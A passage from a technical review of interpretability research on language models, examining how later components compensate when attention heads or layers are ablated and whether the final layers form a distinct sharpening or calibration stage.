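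For each prompt, researchers recorded the direct effect of every attention and MLP layer on the logit of the model's top answer. They then resample-ablated one layer and recorded all the direct effects again. In one example, when they ablated attention layer 18 of 32, the direct effect of attention layer 20 rose substantially, while those of the other attention layers hardly changed.

Several MLP layers reacted differently, lowering the logit of the top answer less than they had before the ablation. McGrath and colleagues call this "erasure" because these layers partly cancel what an attention layer has written, and stop doing so when that layer's contribution is removed.

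To measure both reactions across the whole dataset, they ablated every layer in turn and calculated

compensation = sum over later layers of (direct effect after the ablation − direct effect before)

They then compared this sum with the ablated layer's own direct effect. The relationship was closest at attention layer 23, where a straight line explained 92 percent of the variance. That figure measures how predictable the compensation was, not how complete. In the middle layers, where these effects were strongest, later layers restored about 70 percent of the lost logit. Compensation was incomplete on average for every layer after layer 13. The comparison doesn't work for early layers, because ablating them does a lot of damage even though they have almost no direct effect.

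The source of the compensation also depended on which layer was ablated. Later attention layers accounted for much more of it after ablations in earlier layers than after ablations at layer 23, where almost all of it came from MLP layers that erased less. The paper's strongest statistical result therefore mainly reflects reduced erasure, so the image of a new head growing in place of an old one doesn't fit it very well.

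McGrath and colleagues use a toy model to explain why an ablation alone can't show whether a later component cancels an earlier one's signal or acts as a backup for it. In the first case, the earlier component contributes x to an output and the later one responds by contributing −x, so the output is zero with or without the earlier component. In the second case, the later component normally contributes nothing but supplies x when the earlier one is missing, so the output is always x. Removing the earlier component therefore leaves the output unchanged in both cases.

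### Negative heads with less to suppress

Both kinds of compensation occur in GPT-2 Small on the IOI task. Without the name movers, earlier layers predict "Mary" less strongly, so the negative heads L10H7 and L11H10 suppress it less.

McDougall and colleagues measured how much this matters. They ablated the name movers and compared each later head's contribution to the logit difference before and after. A head's share of the self-repair was the change in its own contribution, divided by the total change across all later components. L10H7 and L11H10 together accounted for 39 percent. (The figure belongs to the pair, although it is easy to read the paper's abstract as attributing it to L10H7.)

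The two negative heads also compensate for each other. If L10H7 doesn't lower the score of a copied token, the token is still a strong prediction when the residual stream reaches L11H10, which then suppresses it more. McDougall and colleagues removed L10H7's influence on later components while leaving its direct contribution to the logits in place. The model's loss rose because L11H10 suppressed tokens that L10H7 had already suppressed. When they left L10H7's influence on L11H10 intact, the loss rose only about half as much.

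### Backup heads that start copying

The backup name movers account for much of the remaining compensation in IOI. Gong, Lu and colleagues measured how they take over in *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026). In their sentences, the right name led by 2.57 points. Removing the three name movers reduced the lead only to 2.29. The eight backup heads already contributed a combined 0.57 directly in the normal run, and this roughly tripled to 1.68 after the removal.

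They then removed the name movers again, but held the backups at their normal outputs. This lowered the lead by 0.57 compared with letting the backups respond, which is strong evidence that the extra copying sustains the answer. The drop is only about half of the 1.11 points that the backups had gained, which suggests that other components compensated for the frozen backups.

McDougall and colleagues found that changes in attention partly explain why these heads copy more when the name movers are missing. In a normal run, the name movers' output makes the backup heads attend less to the name the name movers have copied, and makes the negative heads attend more to it. Removing the name movers reverses both effects, and both reversals help the right answer.

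But the two kinds of head respond to different information. L10H7 responds largely to how strongly the model predicts "Mary", which the residual stream represents along that token's unembedding vector. McDougall and colleagues removed the component along that vector from the change that the ablation causes in the residual stream, then passed the rest of the change to the later heads. This made little difference to most backup heads. Something else in the name movers' output suppresses them, but the researchers could not identify it.

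### A smaller normalization scale

Self-repair can also occur even when no later head or neuron changes its output, because removing a head often reduces the scale that the final normalization divides by, which enlarges every remaining contribution.

Rushing and Nanda derive the size of this effect for a head whose output goes straight to the final residual stream. If s is the scale in the normal run and s′ the scale after the ablation,

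change in logit = (s/s′ − 1) × logit + (s/s′) × change in direct effect

Take a right token with a logit of 10, a head with a direct effect of 0.5 that the ablation reduces to zero, and a scale ratio s/s′ of 1.02. Then

change in logit = 0.02 × 10 + 1.02 × (−0.5) = 0.20 − 0.51 = −0.31

self-repair = −0.31 − (−0.5) = 0.19

A 2 percent change in scale has restored 38 percent of the head's direct effect, because the scale multiplies the whole logit, which is usually much larger than any one head's contribution.

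However, most of this repair makes little difference to the prediction. Suppose the right token has a logit of 10 before the ablation and its strongest rival, to which the head contributes nothing, has 8. After the ablation, the right token has 9.69 and the rival has risen to 8.16, because the smaller scale raises the rival's logit too. The lead is now 1.53 points, compared with 1.5 if the scale had stayed the same. Normalization has restored 0.19 points of the right token's logit but only 0.03 points of its lead. Rushing and Nanda give a formula for this relative effect, which is more useful for judging whether the model's answer stays the same.

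They attribute the fall in scale to components often writing in similar directions. If a head writes in roughly the same direction as the rest of the stream, removing its output shortens the stream, and an unrelated replacement is unlikely to restore the length. They tested this on L11H2 in Pythia-160M, using the 2 percent of tokens where the head had its largest direct effect. The scale fell on about 91 percent of these tokens under resample ablation, 99 percent under mean ablation and all of them under zero ablation.

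Pythia models run attention and the MLP in parallel within each layer, so no head or neuron comes after a last-layer head, and any self-repair after removing one must come from the final normalization. Rushing and Nanda still found self-repair when they ablated these heads. Zero-ablating one sometimes even raised the correct token's logit, although the head had been contributing to that logit.

#### What the 30 percent refers to

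Rushing and Nanda's best-known number is the roughly 30 percent they attribute to normalization. They describe it as a share of the head's direct effect in one part of the paper and as a share of the self-repair in the discussion, but these are different quantities. For example, if a head has a direct effect of 0.5, total self-repair is 0.3 and normalization supplies 0.15 of it, then normalization has restored 30 percent of the direct effect but accounts for 50 percent of the self-repair.

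According to the paper's appendix, the repair due to normalization was measured as a share of the direct effect. For each head, the calculation took the 2 percent of tokens where the head's direct effect was largest, divided the repair by that direct effect, and set results below 0 percent to 0 and results above 100 percent to 100. The averages for many layers were near 30 percent.

This clipping keeps a few extreme ratios from dominating the average and making it meaningless, but the clipped average hides a lot of variation. Rushing and Nanda point out that the 30 percent average could partly reflect normalization repairing more than the whole direct effect in 30 percent of cases, and they advise against treating the figure as precise. Some later work is less cautious. For example, *Reading the Gate, Not the Interference* (2026) cites this average as an upper limit on what normalization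 explains.

Whatever the exact size of its effect, normalization doesn't explain the backup heads in IOI. When Gong and colleagues held the scales at their normal values, the backup heads' importance still grew about 80 percent as much as it did when the scales could change.

### Neurons that stop erasing

McGrath and colleagues studied erasure in whole MLP layers, and Rushing and Nanda traced it to individual neurons. Their example shows how erasure produces self-repair. In it, an early component adds x to a logit and a later one responds by adding −0.7x, so the net contribution is 0.3x. Removing the early component eliminates its direct effect of x, but also the later component's −0.7x. The logit therefore falls by only 0.3x, and the measured self-repair is 0.7x. Rushing and Nanda call the missing response anti-erasure.

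Repair happens only if the later component responds to the earlier one. If both merely respond to the same word in the prompt, the −0.7x remains after the ablation and there is no repair.

They looked for such neurons in the final MLP layer of Pythia-160M by ablating L10H11, a head just before that layer. On the tokens where the layer compensated most, they picked out the neuron that compensated most. It usually lowered the correct token's logit in the normal run and lowered it less after the ablation, as anti-erasure predicts. The layer as a whole nearly always raised the correct token's logit, so measuring only the whole layer would have hidden these neurons.

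A few neurons can provide much of the compensation. Llama 7B has 11,008 neurons in each MLP layer, yet on more than 40 percent of the tokens tested, the single neuron that compensated most for head L30H8 restored at least a tenth of the head's direct effect. Which neurons compensate most varies with the text. In the Pythia-160M experiment, no neuron was among the ten that compensated most on more than 16 percent of tokens.

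This variation would make sense if these are the kind of suppression neurons Gurnee and colleagues described, each of which lowers the scores of only one group of tokens. Rushing and Nanda suggest this connection but don't test it. They also estimate that roughly 40 percent of the neurons in the final layer change their direct effects a little after an ablation. Many of these small changes cancel out, so adding up only the ones that help can overstate the total self-repair.

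### Self-repair on ordinary text

Facts and IOI sentences are narrow tests, and a model might compensate well on them but poorly elsewhere. Rushing and Nanda therefore resample-ablated every attention head of Pythia-1B, one at a time, on a million tokens of its training data. They ran similar tests on other Pythia models, two sizes of GPT-2 and Llama 7B.

Some self-repair occurred for many heads in the later layers of these models, though it was incomplete on average. Removing a head usually still lowered the correct token's logit, but by less than the head's direct effect.

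Self-repair varies widely between tokens, even for heads where it is large on average. In Pythia-410M, two heads that seemed to have substantial self-repair on average, L22H11 and L20H6, had little on some tokens and far more than was needed to offset their direct effect on others. If compensation exceeds the direct effect, removing a helpful head improves the prediction. For another head, L20H14, the direct effect on a token had no clear relationship to how much removing the head worsened the prediction. Some of this variation may come from noise in resample ablation.

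Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair probably has no single explanation, and the mechanisms found so far support this. Heads that suppress less, heads that copy more, a smaller normalization scale and neurons that stop erasing all produce the same measured effect. How much each contributes depends on the removed head and the text.

### Gradual refinement or a side effect of ablation

Rushing and Nanda discuss two explanations for why a trained model would compensate for damage that it never encounters in normal use.

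One explanation is the iterative inference hypothesis, which holds that each layer treats the current residual stream as a provisional prediction and moves it closer to the right one. The idea predates its application to language models. *Is One Layer Enough?* (2026), a study of models for tabular data, traces it to work on residual networks from 2017 and 2018. If the hypothesis is correct, several heads can do the same job, and the earliest of them normally does it. When that head is removed, the signal that triggers the job stays in the stream, so a later head does it instead.

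The backup name movers fit this description. Rushing and Nanda found that these heads copy names on some ordinary text even when the name movers are intact, so copying is part of their normal behavior. When the researchers gave the backups the residual stream that the name movers normally read, the backups copied the name.

Rushing and Nanda also point to heads that respond to their own output. They took the output of L21H1 in GPT-2 Medium, multiplied it by three and added it to the stream that the head reads. The head's direct effect fell, and it fell further with a larger multiple. This response would be useful if the output also serves as a signal to other heads that the task is already done. But some heads increase their direct effect instead. The experiment is also artificial, because ordinary text would not add three copies of a head's output to the stream before the head has run.

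Rushing and Nanda had the impression that there is little self-repair when previous token heads or induction heads are removed, though they describe this as anecdotal. The S-inhibition heads in IOI are also an exception, because they do one specific step of a longer computation that other layers can't easily repeat.

The other answer is that self-repair is a side effect of ablation. An ablated model contains combinations of activations that may not occur on any input, and it was not trained to handle them sensibly. Self-repair through normalization is a clear example, since it follows arithmetically from how the ablation shortens the residual stream. Rushing and Nanda suspected that other instances might also prove uninteresting once understood.

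*Is One Layer Enough?* cites self-repair as support for iterative inference, while Rushing and Nanda use iterative inference to explain self-repair. Using the hypothesis in both ways is legitimate only if it explains the results better than the alternatives do, so the later experiments that distinguish between these explanations are more informative than further examples of compensation.

### Whether any damage will do

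If compensation were a general reaction to an abnormal internal state, removing other heads that cause similar damage should also make the backup name movers more important. To test this, Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for the 16 that best matched the name movers in harm to the IOI task, size of the change in the output, and depth.

For each set, they removed the three heads and ranked the remaining heads by how much their importance had grown. They scored each ranking by the chance that it placed a known backup head above a head that isn't a backup, so a random ranking would score 0.5 on average. Removing the name movers gave 0.94, while the matched sets averaged 0.40, which is no better than chance. The backups therefore respond specifically to the loss of the name movers.

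*Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) reached a similar conclusion about a vision model that combines attention and Mamba layers. It compared ablations with random changes of the same size and found that compensation depended on what the removed block had computed.

These results count against the idea that backups respond to damage in general. They are compatible with a narrower version of the side-effect explanation, in which a component that is useful in normal runs also happens to offset the ablation.

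### Compensation within the normal range

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) defend a strong form of that explanation in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*. They argue that the components that compensate were already opposing the ablated component in the normal model, and that the ablation only removes what they were opposing.

They tested this by changing important neurons gradually instead of deleting them. Four instruction-tuned models, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters, had to judge whether statements were true or false. Every statement had a partner of the opposite truth value that differed only in the fact it asserted. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for more than half of the verdict. The researchers moved these core neurons in steps from their activation on one statement to their activation on its partner. At each step, they measured how much other neurons and directions in the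 model contributed to the right verdict, and described the result with a straight line:

contribution = baseline + γ × λ

Here λ is 1 in the normal run, −1 when the core neurons have the partner's activation, and 0 halfway between the two. A negative γ means the component opposes the core neurons, and Ahmad and colleagues call such a component a counterweight. A backup that switched on only after the core signal disappeared would stay flat at first and then rise, whereas a component that always opposes the core neurons would change steadily from the start.

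The researchers tested 81 later components, which they had chosen because they raise or lower words related to truth. Of these, 52 were counterweights, 16 supported the core neurons, and 13 showed no reliable response. Because of how the components were chosen, these proportions don't describe the whole model. In Gemma 2 9B, one counterweight reduced the margin for the right answer on true statements by 1.42 in the normal run, but added 0.47 to it when the core neurons were set to their partner's activation.

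They checked the lines against measurements at two intermediate steps that they hadn't used for fitting. The lines predicted 65 to 91 percent of the variance, depending on the model. Joining the nearest measured points did considerably better, as did a slightly curved line, so the response isn't exactly linear, but it is gradual, which is what matters for the argument.

Ahmad and colleagues repeated the experiment on IOI in GPT-2 Small. They exchanged the names and moved the outputs of two name movers, L9H6 and L9H9, towards their outputs for the exchanged sentence. Ten of the circuit's heads come late enough to respond. Seven of them, including several backup heads, had an approximately linear response, and all seven opposed the name movers. L10H7's response was seven times as steep as the next steepest.

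L11H10 at first seemed to be an exception because its response fell and then rose. This happened because L11H10 reads much of the name movers' signal after L10H7 has changed it. Moving L10H7 together with the name movers made L11H10's response nearly straight and almost four times as steep.

This is the best evidence so far that much self-repair comes from processes that also operate in the undamaged model. Unlike a deletion, the experiment keeps the altered components between values they take on real text. The model's state is still partly unnatural, because the altered neurons carry information about one statement while the rest of the model is processing another. Ordinary ablations can produce even less natural states. For 40 percent of the IOI sentence pairs, mean ablation put L9H6 outside the range between its two normal values.

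Ahmad and colleagues go too far in concluding that self-repair has a single explanation. They tested only one verdict task and ten heads on IOI, and the noisy results on ordinary text remain unexplained. Normalization is another exception. It accounted for at most 4.5 percent of the change in the most prominent counterweights in the three models they checked, but they swapped activations instead of removing them, which doesn't necessarily shorten the residual stream. They also accept that normalization has a real effect in deletion experiments.

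Their results are also hard to reconcile with the simplest version of iterative inference, in which each layer only moves the prediction towards the right answer. The experiments used only statements that the model classified correctly, and many counterweights reduced its confidence in these correct answers. The hypothesis can still explain counterweights if refinement includes reducing confidence, but it then needs evidence that they make the model better calibrated.

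### Neighbouring layers that cancel each other

If later components oppose earlier ones all the time, the opposition should be visible without ablation. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports the cosine of the angle between the vectors that neighbouring layers write to the residual stream, measured on about 100,000 tokens of ordinary text. The cosine is 1 if the vectors point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

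In Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2, the average for neighbouring layers was about −0.2, so each layer partly reversed the one before it. Layers further apart did not show this pattern. In OLMo 7B, the cancellation was absent 5 percent of the way through training and had begun to appear by 21 percent, so the model learned it.

Patrawala and colleagues then changed the strength of one layer's output before the next layer read it. Doubling the output made the next layer oppose it more, and weakening it reduced the opposition roughly in proportion. When they removed the output entirely, the next layer often wrote in the direction of the missing vector, as expected from self-repair. The researchers caution that removing the output creates a condition far from any the model normally encounters, and that the replacement may have a separate cause.

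The opposition is selective. They analysed how a layer responds to small changes in its input and found that it cancels some of the strongest directions in the previous layer's output almost completely, while amplifying others by about half. They propose that a layer writes several candidate pieces of information and the next layer removes those that don't suit the context. This would be a kind of iterative refinement, but they didn't test this directly.

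This pattern can't be the general explanation of self-repair, because it is absent from GPT-2, where researchers have documented self-repair most thoroughly. The pattern is also most pronounced in the first two thirds of a model, whereas most of the self-repair in Rushing and Nanda's experiments occurred in later layers.

### What training might gain from it

Wang and colleagues suspected that dropout was responsible for the backup heads because it encourages redundancy. McGrath and colleagues ruled this out as a general explanation, since their Chinchilla model still compensated despite being trained without dropout. Dropout could still make compensation stronger in models that use it.

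McGrath and colleagues were puzzled that a model would devote parameters to protecting against damage that never occurs in use. They speculated that training might occasionally break a component, which would have the same effect as dropout, but nobody has shown that this happens often enough to explain the compensation.

Some mechanisms that compensate for a removed component are also useful in the intact model, which explains why the model would learn them even if no component ever failed. L10H7 lowers the intact model's loss by suppressing bad copies, and the backup name movers copy names on other text. This explanation doesn't yet cover the counterweights in the true-or-false task, because their benefit to the intact model is unknown.

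Training a model only to do a task better can also strengthen compensation. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) fine-tuned a model on IOI sentences and measured the self-repair of the name mover L9H9. Self-repair rose steadily until an abrupt change late in training. The paper suggests that dropout and a growing number of backup heads caused the increase, but leaves testing both explanations to later work.

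## Whether the final layers form a separate stage of inference

Lad and colleagues argue that a model's computation has four distinct stages, and that suppression in the last layers is part of the fourth, which they call residual sharpening.

| Stage | Where | What the layers do | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detokenization | First few layers | Combine neighbouring tokens into words and names | Heads attend mostly to nearby tokens, and deleting the first layer ruins the output |
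| Feature engineering | Up to about the middle | Work out features such as which sense of a word applies | Probes for word meaning improve, but the logit lens shows little progress towards the next token |
| Prediction ensembling | From about the middle | Turn the features into predictions | Prediction neurons appear, and logit lens readings approach the final output |
| Residual sharpening | Roughly the last tenth | Remove leftover features and adjust the distribution | Suppression neurons outnumber prediction neurons, and MLP outputs grow |

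The newest version of *Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (Lad, Lee and colleagues, 2025) renames the last stage "residual calibration" and calls the whole account a hypothesis, where the previous version called it a framework. Lad and colleagues accept that the boundaries are approximate, that one layer can take part in several stages, and that individual tokens may not follow the average pattern.

The hypothesis allows for so many exceptions that it isn't obvious what would count against it. A reasonable minimum for calling the final layers a separate stage is that behaviour changes within a few layers and that several independent measures change at about the same depth. Late layers that suppress predictions only slightly more than the layers before them would be part of a trend rather than a separate stage.

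### Deleting and swapping layers

The hypothesis came from experiments in which Lad and colleagues either deleted one layer at a time, so that the residual stream passed unchanged to the next layer, or swapped neighbouring layers, for example by running layer 12 before layer 11. They did this in four GPT-2 and four Pythia models on a million tokens of text, and checked benchmark scores in 16 models from five families, with up to 6.9 billion parameters.

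Most of these changes did surprisingly little damage. With one layer deleted or moved and no further training, the models kept 72 to 95 percent of their original top predictions. Swapping two middle layers did less harm than deleting one. However, deleting or moving the first layer made every model's next-token predictions extremely uncertain. Lad and colleagues conclude that the first layer is an extension of the embedding.

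They also found that the models were more sensitive to changes in the last layers than in the middle ones, which they take as a sign that the last layers do something different. But self-repair would produce the same pattern even if the last layers did nothing special. Many later layers can compensate when a middle layer is missing, but only the final normalization can compensate when the last layer is missing.

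The last layers may also be sensitive to deletion because they tend to write long vectors to the residual stream. Deleting one removes more from the stream and changes the scale of the normalization more. The sensitivity of the last layers and the growth of their outputs are therefore not independent evidence of a separate stage.

An earlier experiment didn't find this sensitivity. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023), which introduced the tuned lens, reports that only the first layer was crucial. Deleting any other layer barely increased perplexity, a measure of prediction error. Perplexity depends only on the probability of the correct token, so it can stay the same when the rest of the distribution changes. That may explain part of the disagreement, but not all of it, since Lad and colleagues also saw large drops in benchmark accuracy when they altered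 the last layer. The two papers may have tested models that behave differently.

Swapping the last two layers is a better test. If the last layer corrects the output of the earlier layers, it should matter that it runs last. In Pythia, the swap leaves the model about as uncertain as removing the first layer does, but GPT-2 models largely keep their predictions. This difference doesn't fit the hypothesis well, because suppression neurons outnumber prediction neurons at the end of both model families. The presence of suppression neurons alone therefore can't explain why the order of the last two layers matters so much in Pythia.

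Swapping the last two layers changes the input to both, so it doesn't show which one fails. The last layer might depend on the second-to-last layer's output, or the second-to-last layer might work poorly on a residual stream that the last layer has already changed. A researcher could distinguish these explanations by swapping the layers but giving one of them its normal input. Only the first explanation would suggest that the last layer responds to what the layer before it left undone.

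### Suppression neurons and larger outputs

Neuron counts provide the most direct evidence for the last stage. Lad and colleagues found that prediction neurons are most common at about 85 percent of a model's depth. In the last tenth of the model's depth, prediction neurons become rarer, while suppression neurons increase sharply and outnumber them.

Over the same last layers, the logit lens reading continues to approach the final output, in some models faster than before. Lad and colleagues reason that if prediction neurons caused the earlier progress, something else must cause this later progress. This is their best argument for a separate stage, but it assumes that the number of prediction neurons is a good measure of their combined effect. A few very active neurons with long output vectors could have more effect than many weak ones, and the test doesn't measure activity.

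The crossover alone is also weak evidence for a separate stage, because the two curves would cross even if prediction neurons gradually became rarer and suppression neurons gradually became more common. An abrupt change would suggest a stage, and the change in GPT-2 Medium is clearly abrupt. But the two classes together make up only a few percent of the neurons in a late GPT-2 layer, compared with up to about 40 percent in the best Phi models. If these neurons define the stage, it should be much stronger in Phi.

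In all 16 models, the length of the MLP output grows with depth and peaks in the final layers. This sounds like a growing influence on the prediction, but the residual stream gets longer too. An MLP output that doubles in length while the stream triples has less influence than before. The relevant quantity is

relative contribution = length of the layer's output / length of the stream it is added to

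Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, measured each layer's relative contribution in Llama 3.1 70B, which has ten times as many parameters as the largest model in the other study. The contribution was fairly steady through the first half of the network, dropped sharply around the middle, and rose again in the last few layers. The late rise suggests that the last few layers in this model differ from those just before them, but it doesn't show that the difference is suppression.

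Lad and colleagues also tried to strengthen the proposed stage by taking blocks of five consecutive layers and running each layer twice before going on to the next. Repeating blocks in the second half of a model consistently lowered the entropy of its final prediction. Repeating layers at 80 to 90 percent of the depth also improved benchmark scores. They show results for Qwen 2.5 models on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible ending to a passage.

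This experiment can't isolate the last stage. Entropy fell when blocks throughout the second half were repeated, and most of that half belongs to the prediction ensembling stage. Five layers make up 10 percent of GPT-2 XL but almost a third of the smallest Llama model, so in shallow models any block that reaches the last layers also includes many earlier ones. The result does show that later layers can continue to narrow a prediction when they run again.

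### Sharpening or flattening

In the models that Lad and colleagues studied, entropy generally falls towards the end, so the prediction becomes more certain, as the name of the "sharpening" stage suggests. In some Pythia models, however, entropy rises in the last layers, which means the distribution becomes flatter.

More suppression can lower or raise entropy, depending on whether the suppressed token was a weak candidate or the most likely one. In the proverb example, with logits of 4 for "love", 3 for "war" and 1 for "peace", the entropy is 0.71. A neuron that lowers "peace" by 1 reduces the entropy to 0.64, while a neuron that lowers "love" by 1 raises it to 0.89.

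The best-understood late components, L10H7 and the strongest entropy neurons, usually reduce confidence. Suppression neurons also often act on strong candidates, since they fire most when a token from their group is likely to come next. "Calibration" is a better name for this mixture, because a model may need to become more certain about one token and less certain about another.

The new name is a stronger claim, however, because a model can become less certain without becoming better calibrated. Testing calibration requires comparing the model's confidence with how often it is right, and entropy and neuron counts don't provide that comparison. *Calibration Across Layers* (Joshi, Ahmad and Modi, 2025) examines calibration through the depth of the network and describes a distinct phase in the later layers that corrects the model's confidence after it has reached a decision. This supports a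 calibration stage more directly than the neuron counts do, because it separates choosing the answer from adjusting the confidence in it. This correction doesn't require the model to remove leftover features.

### What the last layers remove

Lad and colleagues suggest, on indirect evidence, that the final layers remove features the model no longer needs because they would add noise to the output. For example, a model may need to represent in its middle layers that "bank" means the side of a river, but by the end it needs only a prediction.

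They did find that some information becomes harder to read. They trained linear probes to decide whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, and the probes were most accurate in the middle layers and less accurate towards the end. Even the best scored below about 65 percent, where guessing would give 50. But a probe can fail because other vectors have grown longer and obscure the feature, even if nothing has removed it. The decline also begins well before the last tenth of the network, so a stage that begins there can't have caused most of it.

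Nobody has shown that suppression neurons erase the features that the probes detect. A neuron could lower a token's logit without changing a feature such as the sense of "bank". These neurons also tend to fire when the token they suppress is likely to come next, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they remove obsolete features.

Some leftover features may be harmless. Removing a feature from the unembedding's effective null space, for example, would only make the model more confident. To say that the last layers remove noise, we would need to know which features they remove and what happens if those features stay.

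### A change in the middle of a larger model

Csordás and colleagues describe the second half of a network differently. Using ten school mathematics problems, they measured the cosine similarity between each layer's output and the residual stream it is added to. They interpret a negative value as the layer erasing what is in the stream, a positive value as strengthening it, and a value near zero as writing something new.

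In Llama 3.1 70B, the first layer's cosine was near zero, and the cosines were mostly positive for a short stretch after it. The remaining layers in the first half tended to have negative cosines, meaning they erased what was already in the stream. The sign changed abruptly around the middle, and later layers tended to strengthen what was there. If the final layers mainly suppressed leftover features, one might have expected them to erase instead.

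The two findings are compatible, though, because the cosine compares a layer's output with the whole stream. Suppose the stream has a component of 10 that supports the prediction and a leftover component of 4 at right angles to it. A layer adds 1 to the first and subtracts 1.5 from the second. It has removed more than a third of the leftover, yet

cosine = (10 × 1 − 4 × 1.5) / (10.8 × 1.8) ≈ 0.21

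Csordás and colleagues would count this layer as strengthening the stream. They mention a related limitation, that their measure misses new features when a layer also strengthens or erases old ones.

A positive cosine doesn't imply a sharper prediction. If the last layer wrote a vector pointing exactly along the stream, the cosine would be 1, but the final normalization would remove the extra length and leave the output unchanged. The cosines rule out a last stage that erases most of the stream's contents, but not one that removes small, selected parts of them.

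Csordás and colleagues also skipped layers and measured how much each later layer reacted:

influence of layer s on layer l = length of the change in l's output when s is skipped / length of l's normal output

Layers in the second half had little influence on one another, although skipping them still changed the prediction. When the researchers skipped a layer only at earlier token positions and measured the effect at later ones, layers in the second half had almost no effect, except for a few at the very top. The researchers took the largest effect over all positions and prompts, so averaging can't explain why these effects were small.

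This clearly divides the layers into a first half that prepares information for other layers and later tokens, and a second half that refines the prediction for the current token. Logit lens readings also begin to approach the final output at about the middle. Several measures therefore change at the same depth, which is the kind of evidence needed to identify a stage. The main evidence for a separate stage near the end is that the layers' contributions start growing again. A few of the top layers also affect later tokens, but if anything this counts against a stage devoted to finishing the current prediction.

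The depth at which these changes occur seems to scale with the size of the network. Csordás and colleagues trained linear maps to predict the residual stream of Qwen 2.5 14B from that of the 1.5-billion-parameter version. Layers at the same relative depth matched best, as if the larger model spread similar steps over more layers. This partly justifies describing stages as fractions of a network's depth, but it is just as compatible with a gradual process that takes smaller steps in deeper models.

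### Early guesses and later revisions

Gupta and colleagues propose a "guess-then-refine" account, which has no separate last stage. On this account, early layers favour very common tokens because these are the best guesses without information about the context, and later layers revise the guesses as information accumulates. The flip rate, the share of a layer's top-ranked tokens that differ from the final prediction, falls with depth. When the first layer's top token is rare, the model almost always replaces it.

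Guess-then-refine explains why later layers often lower the rank of tokens that earlier layers favoured. If "the" ranks first at an early layer and "Paris" ranks first at the end, the layers in between must have removed the lead of "the". But a falling flip rate doesn't show whether they suppressed "the" or only raised "Paris", and either would count as refinement.

The researchers found a clearer division when a model had to choose from a few options. In multiple-choice questions, the middle layers of Pythia-6.9B moved the letters A, B, C and D to the top of the ranking, and later layers determined which one ranked first. To check this without a lens, the researchers ran the model on a task with the answers "positive" and "negative", copied the residual stream at the answer position, and inserted it at the same layer while the model answered a multiple-choice question. The model still gave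 one of the four letters when the insertion was at an early layer, but answered "positive" or "negative" when it was at a later one.

The experiment provides good causal evidence for two phases, but both concern selecting an answer. It doesn't distinguish a third phase in which the final layers only adjust the result. The rest of the study is also poorly suited to finding one, because the tuned lens tends to hide systematic changes in the last layers.

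### Models that repeat their layers

Looped language models pass the residual stream through the same block of layers several times before predicting a token, which makes it possible to separate a layer's place in the network from when it runs. Some also have opening layers that run once before the loop and closing layers, called the coda, that run once after it.

*A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (Blayney, Arroyo et al., 2026) compared four looped models with ordinary transformers. In Llama models that other researchers had converted to loops, the opening layers handle the first stage of inference, the repeated block cycles through the middle stages, and the closing layers (the coda) handle the last. Ouro, a 1.4-billion-parameter model trained with loops from the start, has no coda. Its 24 layers run four times, and each pass resembles a complete ordinary model.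 Suppression neurons are in the repeated block or in the coda.

In Ouro's later passes, the logit lens becomes less accurate in the early layers and then recovers. The model therefore moves the residual stream out of a prediction-ready form, processes it, and moves it back. So its final layers return the stream to that form several times, including three times before the model has finished.

Particular layers repeat the same role on each pass, so the pattern is less likely to be just a slow drift over the whole computation. However, Ouro's training rewards good predictions after every pass, which may be why each pass ends with refinement. Blayney and colleagues therefore trained small looped models with a reward only for the final prediction, and report that these models also developed stages.

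Blayney and colleagues' results don't establish residual sharpening as a separate stage. They use a three-stage scheme in which everything from the first plausible prediction to the final distribution counts as refinement, and they track refinement by the accuracy of the logit lens. That measure would hardly change if a model only adjusted its confidence. The stages also aren't universal. In Huginn, a looped model that normalizes the residual stream after every layer, attention follows a different pattern from that of every ordinary model they compared it with, which they attribute to the extra normalization.

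### Tokens that settle late

If the last tenth of a network's layers form a separate stage, they should start with a finished prediction. For many tokens the prediction is ready by then, but for others it is still changing substantially. *Think Deep, Not Just Long* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) studied these late-changing tokens in reasoning models, which write out long solutions before answering. The models include OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B and a 70-billion-parameter Llama trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1.

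At each layer, they compared the logit lens distribution with the final one using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetrical relative of the KL divergence:

JSD(P, Q) = H((P + Q) / 2) − H(P) / 2 − H(Q) / 2

H is entropy. A token settles at the first layer where the divergence is 0.5 or less, and it counts as a "deep-thinking token" if it settles in the last 15 percent of layers. In one example from GPT-OSS-120B, words such as "and" and "is" settled early, while the results after "+" or "=" and the final answer settled late. After the model had written the answer "13" once, the token settled earlier when the model repeated it.

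The cut-off of 0.5 is lenient. If the model ends up certain of a token, an earlier layer meets the cut-off as soon as it gives that token about 30 percent of the probability (or less, depending on the base of the logarithm). When a token settles late, its prediction is therefore still far from its final form with only 15 percent of the layers left, and the last layers change it substantially. The definition also misses tokens that settle early, change, and change back, so late revision may be more common than this definition indicates.

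Correct answers tended to have a larger share of tokens that settled late. The correlation between this share and accuracy averaged 0.69 and was positive in 30 of 32 combinations of model and benchmark, while the correlation between answer length and accuracy averaged −0.59. These correlations use the averages of five groups of answers, which removes most of the noise, so the share would much less reliably predict whether a single answer is correct.

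This evidence is consistent with a tendency to suppress in the last layers, but it counts against a boundary at a fixed depth. In the same layer, the model may be adjusting its confidence when it predicts "and" but still computing the answer when it predicts the result of a sum. Averages over all tokens would hide this difference because easy tokens are so common. Chen and colleagues' formula also applies the unembedding without the final normalization, so part of the late change they measure may come from growth in the residual stream's norm.

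### How to tell a stage from a gradual trend

A first step would be to measure how far each layer's suppression neurons lower logits on real text, and how much the layer changes the ranking and the calibration error, separately for tokens that settle early and late. If the final layers form a separate stage, all three measures should change abruptly within the same few layers, and that change should follow the point at which the token settles. If there is only a gradual trend, the measures should change smoothly, or abruptly at unrelated depths.

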